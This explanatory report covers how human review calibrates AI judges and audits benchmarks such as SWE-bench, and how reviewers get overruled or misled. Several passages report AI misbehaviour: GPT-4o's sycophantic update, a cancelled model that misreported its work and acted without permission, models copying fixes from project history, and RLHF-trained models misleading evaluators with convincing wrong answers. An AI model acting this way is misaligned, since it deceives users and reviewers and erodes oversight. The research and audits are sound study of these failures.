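Even a judge with stable error rates can take more human work to calibrate than it saves. For the corrected estimate, Choi and colleagues derive this approximate variance (the square of the standard error):

variance ≈ [ q(1 − q) ÷ M + a² × t(1 − t) ÷ n₁ + (1 − a)² × f(1 − f) ÷ n₀ ] ÷ (t − f)²

The judge gives M verdicts and passes a share q of the outputs. People measure its true-positive rate t on n₁ correct outputs and its false-positive rate f on n₀ wrong ones. More verdicts reduce only the uncertainty in q, so even unlimited verdicts would leave the uncertainty in t and f from the human labels. If people instead check n outputs directly, the variance of the estimated accuracy is a(1 − a) ÷ n, where a is the true share of correct outputs.

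About 184 direct human checks would estimate the accuracy of Zhou's untrained model with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Reaching the same precision by calibrating the judge would take about 1,960 human labels, even with unlimited judge verdicts and the best possible split between correct and wrong outputs.

That judge was small and lenient, so Choi and colleagues' tests with newer models are a fairer comparison. Eight models judged one another's answers, giving 56 pairs of judge and tested model. Calibration needed fewer human labels than direct checking in only 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro, a test that includes images.

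The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, where 100 calibration labels were equivalent to 145 direct checks. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, 100 labels were equivalent to only 25 direct checks, although 84% of the verdicts were right. GPT-5.5 answers about 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would be right just as often without telling good answers from bad. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much human work it can save.

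The verdicts also cost money. Calibration became cheaper than direct checking once a human label cost more than about $0.09 with the best of the six pairs, or $21.55 with the least favourable. These figures leave out the work of finding enough correct and wrong outputs for the calibration sample, so the real savings would be smaller.

### Combining many verdicts with a few checks

Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, avoids relying on old error rates. In its simplest form,

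estimate = average judge score on all outputs + average of (human label − judge score) on a random sample

With Zhou's figures, the estimate is 0.72 − 0.51 = 0.21 before training and 0.94 − 0.74 = 0.20 after. It stays correct because the correction comes from the same batch as the verdicts, but each new checkpoint needs a new sample of human labels.

A bad judge still contributes little. In this simple form, the untrained model's verdicts would require about 60% more human labels than direct checking. Later versions of the method give a judge's scores less weight when they are less informative. With the best weight, the verdicts would save about 8% of the labels before training and less than 1% after training in the first run. Choi and colleagues' comparison covers only the calibration formula, so it doesn't show how such methods would have performed with their judges.

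Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, also use the judges' scores to choose which outputs people check. A statistical model learns from earlier human labels to predict the label for each new output and to estimate how uncertain that prediction is. More uncertain outputs get a higher chance of a human check, but no output's chance falls below a fixed minimum. In a simplified version, each output contributes

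prediction, if nobody checks it

prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ chance of a check, if somebody does

Suppose the judge predicts 0.9 for a wrong answer, which a human would label 0, and the chance of a check is 10%. The answer contributes 0.9 to the estimate without a check and 0.9 − 9 = −8.1 with one. The expected contribution is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−8.1) = 0, which is the correct label. The expected contribution equals the human label for any prediction, so bad judges make the estimate less precise without biasing it.

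Gao and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 10,000 outputs, each with scores from three artificial judges. The table gives the average width of a 95% interval, in percentage points. The column for human labels alone comes from the standard formula, and the other two columns are Gao and colleagues' results.

| Outputs that people check | Human labels alone | Judges plus random checks | Judges plus adaptive checks |
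|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.8 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 6.2 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| 15% | 5.1 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the judges, and choosing the checks adaptively adds a smaller gain. With adaptive checks, the intervals contained the true value in 94.6% to 95.6% of the simulations, close to the intended 95%.

The researchers then made all three judges fail together on about 8% of the outputs by reversing their response to a hidden factor that influenced the human labels. The method remained valid and still needed fewer human labels than competing methods. It also remained valid when the correlation between the judges' errors rose from 0.16 to 0.82.

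Having humans check the outputs on which the judges disagreed worked much worse than having them check a random sample. One likely reason is that judges with a shared weakness often agree on a wrong answer.

Gao and colleagues also allow for reviewers who watch the results come in and stop when the answer seems clear. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't, because every extra look is another chance to stop when the results happen to be misleading. Their intervals are "anytime-valid", meaning that in at least 95% of audits, every interval from the first check to the last contains the true value.

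The method gets this guarantee by imagining a gambler who bets against each possible value of the accuracy, in a game that is fair if that value is the true one. A gambler who starts with 1 unit and plays a fair game without going into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the method rules out a value once the bets against it have turned 1 unit into 20. Being able to stop at any time makes the intervals wider. With 20% of outputs checked, the final interval was 5.4 points wide, compared with 3.4 for an interval calculated once at the end.

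The method estimated how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with human preferences on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. It needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 points wide, 21% fewer than the best competing method. Its guarantee assumes that the human labels are correct and that the population of outputs doesn't change. Each training update to a policy changes that population, so an auditor would have to freeze a checkpoint, finish the audit and start again for the next one.

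### How many people a panel of 32 judges can replace

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested whether using more model judges could replace human checks altogether. They ran 32 models on questions from ChaosNLI, a collection in which 100 people labelled each question. In two of the tasks, MNLI-m and SNLI, labellers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, αNLI, they choose the better of two explanations.

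Their main measure asks how many randomly chosen people would reproduce the full human vote as closely as the panel does. Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% between three labels. The expected squared error of a single person's label is

1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54

and with m people it falls to 0.54 ÷ m. If the judges split 90%, 10% and 0%, their squared error is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. The panel is then worth 0.54 ÷ 0.14, or about 3.9 people, on that question. Li and colleagues average the errors over 1,000 questions per task before making the comparison.

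| How the worth of 32 judges is measured | MNLI-m | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the human vote | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Independent votes, counting only right and wrong | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Diversity of the judges' errors | 4.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

How closely a panel matches the human vote is the most relevant measure for someone who wants to replace human labels. The diversity measure gives higher figures because it ignores the size of the errors and whether they cancel out in the average. A panel can make many different kinds of mistakes and still end up far from the human vote.

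Kohli's nine judges were worth about two independent votes, and 32 judges are worth hardly more by that measure. If additional judges resembled the existing ones, a panel of any size could match the human vote no better than about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people would on the three tasks. The 32 judges had already reached at least 94% of those limits.

Choosing a panel's judges more carefully helps a little. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. In all eight tests, including one on online comments labelled for toxicity, they found a panel that was both more accurate and more diverse. The removed judges were among the six most accurate but duplicated one another's errors.

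Many ChaosNLI questions have no single right answer, so these figures may not carry over to mathematics or code. Also, no policy had been trained to satisfy the 32 judges, and Zhou's results suggest that a panel could become less useful during such training.

### Why audit labels must stay out of training

An audit of a policy estimates how well it performs on unchecked outputs. If developers train the policy on the audited answers, it can improve on those questions without improving elsewhere, and a second test on the same questions will overstate its accuracy. The policy can also learn the labelers' habits, including their mistakes.

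Audit labels can influence the policy without entering the training data. Suppose a developer audits 20 checkpoints with 100 fresh checks each and keeps the one with the highest score. If every checkpoint has a true accuracy of 50%, the best score will average about 59% by chance. A new sample of 100 checks on the chosen checkpoint would remove this bias. Repeatedly changing a judge's prompt until it does well on the audit sample also inflates its score.

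The adaptive method also learns from its human labels, but only to improve its predictions and choose later checks. It makes each prediction before it receives the label for that output, and the policy under audit never trains on the labels.

Old audit labels can still be useful for training. Developers who train on them need a fresh sample to find out whether the training worked, so they have to keep paying for human checks as long as the policy keeps changing.

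### Cheap errors and ruinous ones

Whether random human checks are enough depends on how much harm a single error can do. Paul Christiano's essay *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. In such a situation, only average behaviour matters, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

Christiano states the aim formally. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, T the total number of decisions, and k the delay before the system can learn from a decision, measured in further decisions. Compared with a system that always acts as intended, the total loss should be at most of the order of

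ρ × k × √T

Suppose a bad decision costs at most $10 and retraining lags 1,000 decisions behind. Leaving out a constant factor, the limit on the total loss after 100 million decisions is 10 × 1,000 × 10,000, or $100 million, which averages $1 per decision. After 10 billion decisions, the average falls to 10 cents, because the limit grows more slowly than the number of decisions. If one decision could cost a billion dollars, the limit would be too large to offer any protection.

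The argument is that a system that keeps retraining on the decisions it faces will adapt when conditions change, and that its mistakes in the meantime will be affordable. Random sampling suits this situation because it measures average performance. If a fault is too rare to show up in 300 checks and costs $10 each time it occurs, a developer can reasonably wait until it turns up and then correct it.

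The standard proof of the limit covers a simpler class of learning problems. Christiano argues informally that something similar should hold for neural networks, but he can't prove it. His argument also assumes that training has a good objective. More training on a faulty judge's verdicts wouldn't correct the policy, as Zhou's longer runs showed.

Low-stakes decisions can still cause harm together. The essay describes a world in which safeguards slow every large change, so no single decision can do much damage, but conditions get worse through thousands of small steps that people don't understand. A larger sample of human checks wouldn't help if the reviewers couldn't recognise the harm in each step.

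The low-stakes condition fails if a system could interfere with its own training or seize resources before anyone can retrain it, or if a single output could do irreversible damage. In those cases, average performance is the wrong thing to measure. If reviewers check a random sample of 300 outputs and find no errors, the error rate could still be 1%, which would mean 50,000 errors in five million outputs. If exactly one of those five million outputs would do irreversible damage, reviewers would have to check 4.75 million to have a 95% chance of finding it.

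A random check may also find a harmful action too late to undo it. A developer could instead require a person to approve every irreversible action, such as a payment or deletion, before it takes effect. This protects only against dangers the developer can identify in advance.

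## Human review of automated tests in SWE-bench

Developers tend to trust test results more than a model judge's opinion, because a persuasive answer can't change what a program does when it runs. But people write the tests and can get them wrong. Some of the most thorough human checks of such tests cover SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, and its successors.

Each SWE-bench problem starts from a GitHub issue, a bug report or request that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects later resolved. A model receives the issue's text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its change counts as correct if it passes both the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, the same two kinds that DeepSeek uses in training.

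SWE-bench is an evaluation, so its tests score a model but don't change it. In a training environment, the same kind of test produces the reward. A test that rejects correct work lowers a model's score in an evaluation, and one that accepts faulty work raises it. In training, the same faults distort the reward. The reviews described here all concern evaluations, but similar faults can occur in any training task built from a project's history.

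### The screening of 2024

OpenAI suspected that the original benchmark underestimated models' abilities. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reported only that the library ignored a setting called `copy`. To pass, a solution had to display a warning in the exact words that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

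OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to review 1,699 SWE-bench problems. Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 on whether the description left out too much and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any problem that at least one developer rated 2 or 3 on either question.

The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Overall, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the problems and chose 500 of the roughly 540 left for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set contained more easy problems, but average scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as would be expected if the screening removed impossible problems.

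Both rating questions were about reasons a correct solution might fail. Reviewers could comment that a test was easy to cheat, but they didn't have to rate whether a wrong solution would pass it.

### Problems that a strong model kept failing

By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked the faults they reported.

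| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a specific detail of the original fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for behaviour missing from the description | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

One problem concerns pylint, a program that checks Python code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A working solution without a function of that name fails before any test can run. Another problem comes from the mathematics library SymPy, whose developers fixed three bugs in one change. The description covers only one, but the tests cover all three.

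If the reviewers were right, at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, are faulty. OpenAI selected the 138 audited problems based on o3's failures, not at random, so the 59.4% fault rate among them can't be applied to the other 362.

Auditing only the tasks that models fail also determines which faults the reviewers find. Suppose the tests in one version of the `second_largest` task import a helper function called `unique_values` that the description doesn't mention. A model that writes correct code without this helper fails all 64 attempts, so the task enters the audit. In another version, the tests contain no repeated numbers. A model that answers `sorted(numbers)[-2]` passes all 64 times, so the task stays out of the audit even though every answer was wrong. An audit of failures can therefore find many tests that are too strict while missing most that are too lax.

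All 82 faulty problems had passed review by three people in 2024. A reviewer who has only the description and the tests must imagine other ways to solve the problem. Failed attempts by a strong model provide actual examples, which may be why the later audit found so many more faults.

An earlier outside estimate was lower. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, examined 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. They extended that rate to the other problems that few or no systems solved, and estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was faulty. OpenAI's minimum is higher than their upper figure, which is surprising because they say they judged strictly. OpenAI had more reviewers for each problem, and the two groups may also have disagreed about when a vague description makes a test unfair.

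Brand and Denain wrote their report for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still gives the earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

### Passing an unfair test from memory

If the 82 faulty problems were impossible, no model could solve more than 418 of the 500, or 83.6%. But on the discussion site Hacker News, a co-creator of SWE-bench put the top score at 93.9%. A model with that score must have solved more than 50 of the 82. OpenAI's reviewers may have judged some problems too harshly, and a model can sometimes guess a missing detail. The original fix may also have been in the model's training data, because the projects and their histories are public.

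OpenAI found evidence of this in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a setting named `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini did both for one problem when given only its ID. GPT-5 had the original fix and could have revealed it while asking questions, so a separate judge model checked the strongest cases for such leaks, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. The test shows that the models had seen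 some of the answers, but OpenAI doesn't report how many problems were affected, so the effect on their scores is unknown.

Memorization helps a model most when a test is too strict. A model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` passes, while one that solves the same problem independently may fail. If developers used this test as a reward, they would train the model to reproduce the original fix and would not reward a different solution that worked equally well.

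### Models as auditors of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation five months later, after auditing the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how it combined models and people:

1. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
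2. Agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding system, investigated each flagged task. They could run the tests and look at nearby code to see whether it resolved an apparent ambiguity. After several independent investigations, a researcher read the summaries and made the final judgement. This review classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public set.
3. In a parallel review, five software engineers examined each flagged task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the original fix before they saw the automated analysis. They classified 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1%.

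OpenAI's overall estimate of about 30% lies between the two results. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter hadn't flagged, so both counts leave out any faults the filter missed. The engineers may also have expected to find faults in tasks a filter had selected. Mixing in some unflagged tasks, without identifying them, would have tested both the filter and the engineers.

This audit looked for lax tests as well as strict ones. Lax tests were the engineers' most common choice of main fault in 9.4% of the tasks (about 69), compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the review by agents. This was the largest difference between the two reviews. It may be because a strict test leaves an obvious sign, such as an error about a missing function, while recognising a lax one requires someone to think of a wrong solution that would pass.

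The best model had passed 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. Even if it passed all 482 tasks that the engineers didn't classify as broken, it must also have passed at least 105 that they classified as broken. Lax tests could explain 69 of these, so the model must have passed at least 36 for another reason, such as a lucky guess or knowledge of the original fix.

Models can also look up the existing fix while they work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it blocks network access and deletes all project history from after the original issue. These measures prevent copying but don't affect what a model remembers from training.

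OpenAI argues that models now make it practical to find faults that people could once find only with great effort. Outsiders can't easily check its results, though. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either 2026 audit. In 2024, it had released all its reviewers' ratings. OpenAI also competes on these benchmarks, which makes the missing verdicts matter more. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish the results of its audits and leak checks, along with a separate score on any cleaner part of the benchmark.

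### Changes that pass the tests but fail review

To find faulty work that the tests accept, reviewers must examine attempts that passed. METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, did this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers, developers who decide which changes become part of a project, reviewed 296 changes by five models, ranging in age from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The changes addressed 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and were made to the testing tool pytest, the documentation tool Sphinx and scikit-learn.

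Maintainers don't always agree with one another or with past decisions. METR measured this by also having them review 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years before, without telling them who wrote any of the changes. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%.

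Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the model-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted maintainer scores (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes:

- The change didn't resolve the issue or contained a bug.
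- It broke other code in the project.
- The code was poorly written, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.

The first two reasons mean that the tests were too lax, but tests usually aren't designed to detect poor style. The reasons also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to do what the issue asked. With Claude Opus 4, many problems moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

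The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being acceptable. METR then counted every change that was at least about 80% of the way there, a standard that around 85% of the human changes met. The models' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so the results don't depend only on small disagreements about style.

The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer in the study, so the large gap for pytest may reflect one person's standards. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults and doesn't claim that models can't meet the maintainers' standards. All five models are at least a year old, so current models may have a different acceptance rate.

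METR had the maintainers review another 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. They found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid change. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that at least 16% of the problems are faulty. The 27 problems weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the result would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. The reviewers also answered different questions. OpenAI's engineers assessed whether a test could reject a correct solution, while the maintainers judged particular solutions, many of which may have been wrong for other reasons.

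Lax tests remain a problem with newer models. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports a Northwestern University study of 112 security bugs in 84 projects. Many benchmarks for these repairs check only whether the input that used to crash the program still does. The newest Claude model in the study stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' own tests only about 61% of the time. One patch for the programming language PHP stopped the crash by rejecting any unusual input, including input that PHP should accept.

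The maintainers' tests are also imperfect. OpenAI found that tests from a project's history often reject valid alternative repairs. The Northwestern researchers found one correct repair that counted as a failure because a test the agent had added conflicted with the maintainers' test file. Some of the remaining 39% may therefore be acceptable repairs.

### What each group of reviewers could find

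The material that reviewers examined largely determined the faults they could find.

| Review | Material | Faults it could reveal | Faults it would tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Descriptions and tests | Missing requirements and strict tests | Lax tests and leaked solutions |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Problems that o3 often failed, and questions to three models | Missing requirements, strict tests and some leaked solutions | Lax tests on problems that o3 solved |
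| OpenAI, July 2026 | Tasks that a filter flagged | Misleading descriptions, missing requirements, and strict or lax tests | Any fault that the filter missed |
| METR, 2026 | Mostly changes that passed | Bugs and poor code that the tests accept | Most strict tests and leaked solutions |

If a model copies a change from memory, a maintainer who reviews it sees a good solution and accepts it. A test can also be fair and thorough even though its answer has leaked. Detecting a leak requires other evidence, such as the model's reasoning or its answers to direct questions.

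None of these reviews used a random sample of both problems and models' changes, so none can show how often the tests wrongly pass or fail a change across a whole benchmark.

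## When human reviewers are overruled or misled

When developers screened SWE-bench in 2024, OpenAI removed any problem that one or more of them rated badly. People who check a trained model often have less power, and they can also be wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite doubts among its own testers, and withdrew it within days. In an experiment published in 2024, reviewers worked as hard checking a model's answers after its training as before, but accepted more of the wrong ones.

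### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account of the training and the review.

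OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A weighted sum shows how this can happen. OpenAI hasn't published its scores or weights, so this example uses invented ones for two answers to a user with a bad business plan.

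| Answer | Primary signal | User approval | Reward with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Reward with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The scores are the same in both cases, but the second set of weights makes training favour flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results were generally good. In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version and seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, which the company internally calls a "vibe check", and some said its behaviour felt slightly off.

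*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a clearer warning. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the newspaper that the new version was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem informally but left it out of its test results. If the newspaper's sources are right, some testers had identified the fault before the launch.

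OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well. It completed the release on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

### A warning with no fixed weight

The episode supports the view that developers can overrule a spot check in favor of results from larger samples when the check has no stated threshold and can't block a launch. OpenAI described only the safety evaluations among its pre-release checks as blocking, and those dealt mostly with malicious users. A remark that the model feels "slightly off" is hard to weigh against an A/B test result, which is a percentage with a margin of error.

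The larger samples were not better evidence of honesty, because a preference rate measures only what users like, even when 50,000 comparisons bring its margin of error below half a percentage point. The version already in use may also have made the update look less unusual, since an A/B test against a version with the same fault can show only how much worse the new one is. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI restored.

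Suppose OpenAI agrees in advance to stop a launch if the new version endorses users' plainly bad plans at least 10 percentage points more often than the old one. Testers present such plans in 200 conversations with each version. If the old version endorses 20 and the new one 50, the difference is 15 points, with a standard error of 3.7 points. That result would be hard to dismiss as a matter of taste. But OpenAI can set such a threshold only after someone has identified the fault to count, and a company that cancelled every launch over one tester's unease would release very little.

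OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give spot checks more weight. It also said problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B results look good. This gives testers' objections more force in principle, but OpenAI didn't say how many testers must object, how serious the objection must be or who decides.

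Its later reports show more progress in measuring sycophancy than in settling those questions. The GPT-5 system card, quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, gives sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model (lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, researchers had raised concerns during internal testing because the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes pushed ahead with a task without asking permission. Behaviour can therefore block a launch at OpenAI. But this model had also done badly in alignment tests, so the case doesn't show what would happen if testers objected while every measurement looked good.

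### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

Giving reviewers a veto helps only if they can recognise the faults. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could make faults harder to recognise. In the usual form of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people rate answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the policy is trained to increase the predicted rating.

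In the first task, a small Llama 2 model answered questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. It chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 evaluators, all native English speakers and many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the second task, a small DeepSeek model wrote programs, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one. They could write their own tests and run the code.

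Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The researchers chose this rule because students in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. Once training was finished, people evaluated answers to 250 questions or problems for each task.

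| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three experiments. In the first, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. The false-positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't depend on which questions it got right.

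The evaluators hadn't become careless. They used the full three minutes for questions before and after the model was trained. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for at least 71% of the evaluators in each experiment, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

Before training, when the model was wrong, it sometimes argued for one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its wrong arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its incorrect programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas before training they had usually failed the first. The code was also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on those tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the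 remaining errors misled people far less often.

### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found two serious problems with the question task. During training, the policy saw only the first few hundred tokens of each story, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models saw the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story, so they couldn't check whether the answer was right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

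They then ran a corrected version with the reward based on general preferences. They supplied the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original.

Next, they kept the new model and the reasoning but went back to cutting the policy's stories short and hiding the story from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story mattered. But accuracy didn't fall while the reward rose, as it had in their repeat of the original training, so the newer model or its reasoning must also have made a difference. This undercuts their claim that the missing text caused all of the reward hacking.

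Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique. They argued that training software commonly shortens inputs, and that leaving out the story imitates reviewers who have no time to check a long document. The second argument is reasonable for the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the policy should also lack the story. Their original paper didn't mention either restriction.

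The critique affects the programming result less. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if these factors explained most of the effect. A reward based on two tests is weak, but not much weaker than one based on the MBPP problems in Zhang's study, which average about three tests each.

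Nobody in this exchange repeated the human study. Its measurements are still evidence that some wrong answers can mislead people who make a normal effort, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such answers, especially for the question task. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products that learn from users' ratings.

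*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in another setting. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In simulated marketplace tests, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that were technically true but misleading. This supports the general concern, but the tests didn't measure whether a reviewer looking for errors would have caught them.

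### What reviewers' errors do to an audit

Suppose half of a model's programs are correct both before and after training, and reviewers approve 75% of the correct ones. With the false-positive rates from the programming experiment, they would approve about 52% of all programs before training and 61% afterwards. An auditor who saw only these verdicts would report a nine-point improvement, although the programs had not improved.

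Missed errors also weaken the evidence from an audit that finds no errors. The upper bound of about 1% from 300 error-free checks holds only if reviewers recognise every error. If they accept 48% of wrong outputs, the bound rises to about 1.9%, and they would need about 575 error-free checks to bring it back to 1%.

Auditors can still be misled when their verdicts are kept out of training. Wen and colleagues trained policies on a reward that imitated human judgment, without using verdicts from the people who later evaluated the policies. Answers that earned the reward also convinced those evaluators.

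Some human labels don't reflect a stable judgment. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied two sets of human ratings used for RLHF. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A larger panel drawn from the same people would give a steadier average, but many of its answers could still be guesses.

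### Ways to help reviewers

Reviewers can answer a question before they see the model's answer, then accept the model's answer only if it matches their own. This rule worked for Zhou's model judge on mathematics. On questions with two options, reviewers who correctly answer 80% of the questions the model gets wrong would accept 20% of its wrong answers, compared with 65% to 70% in Wen and colleagues' experiment. But the method takes longer, because reading a 5,000-token passage takes roughly 15 minutes, not three, and writing a program can take far longer than judging one. Wen and colleagues didn't test it.

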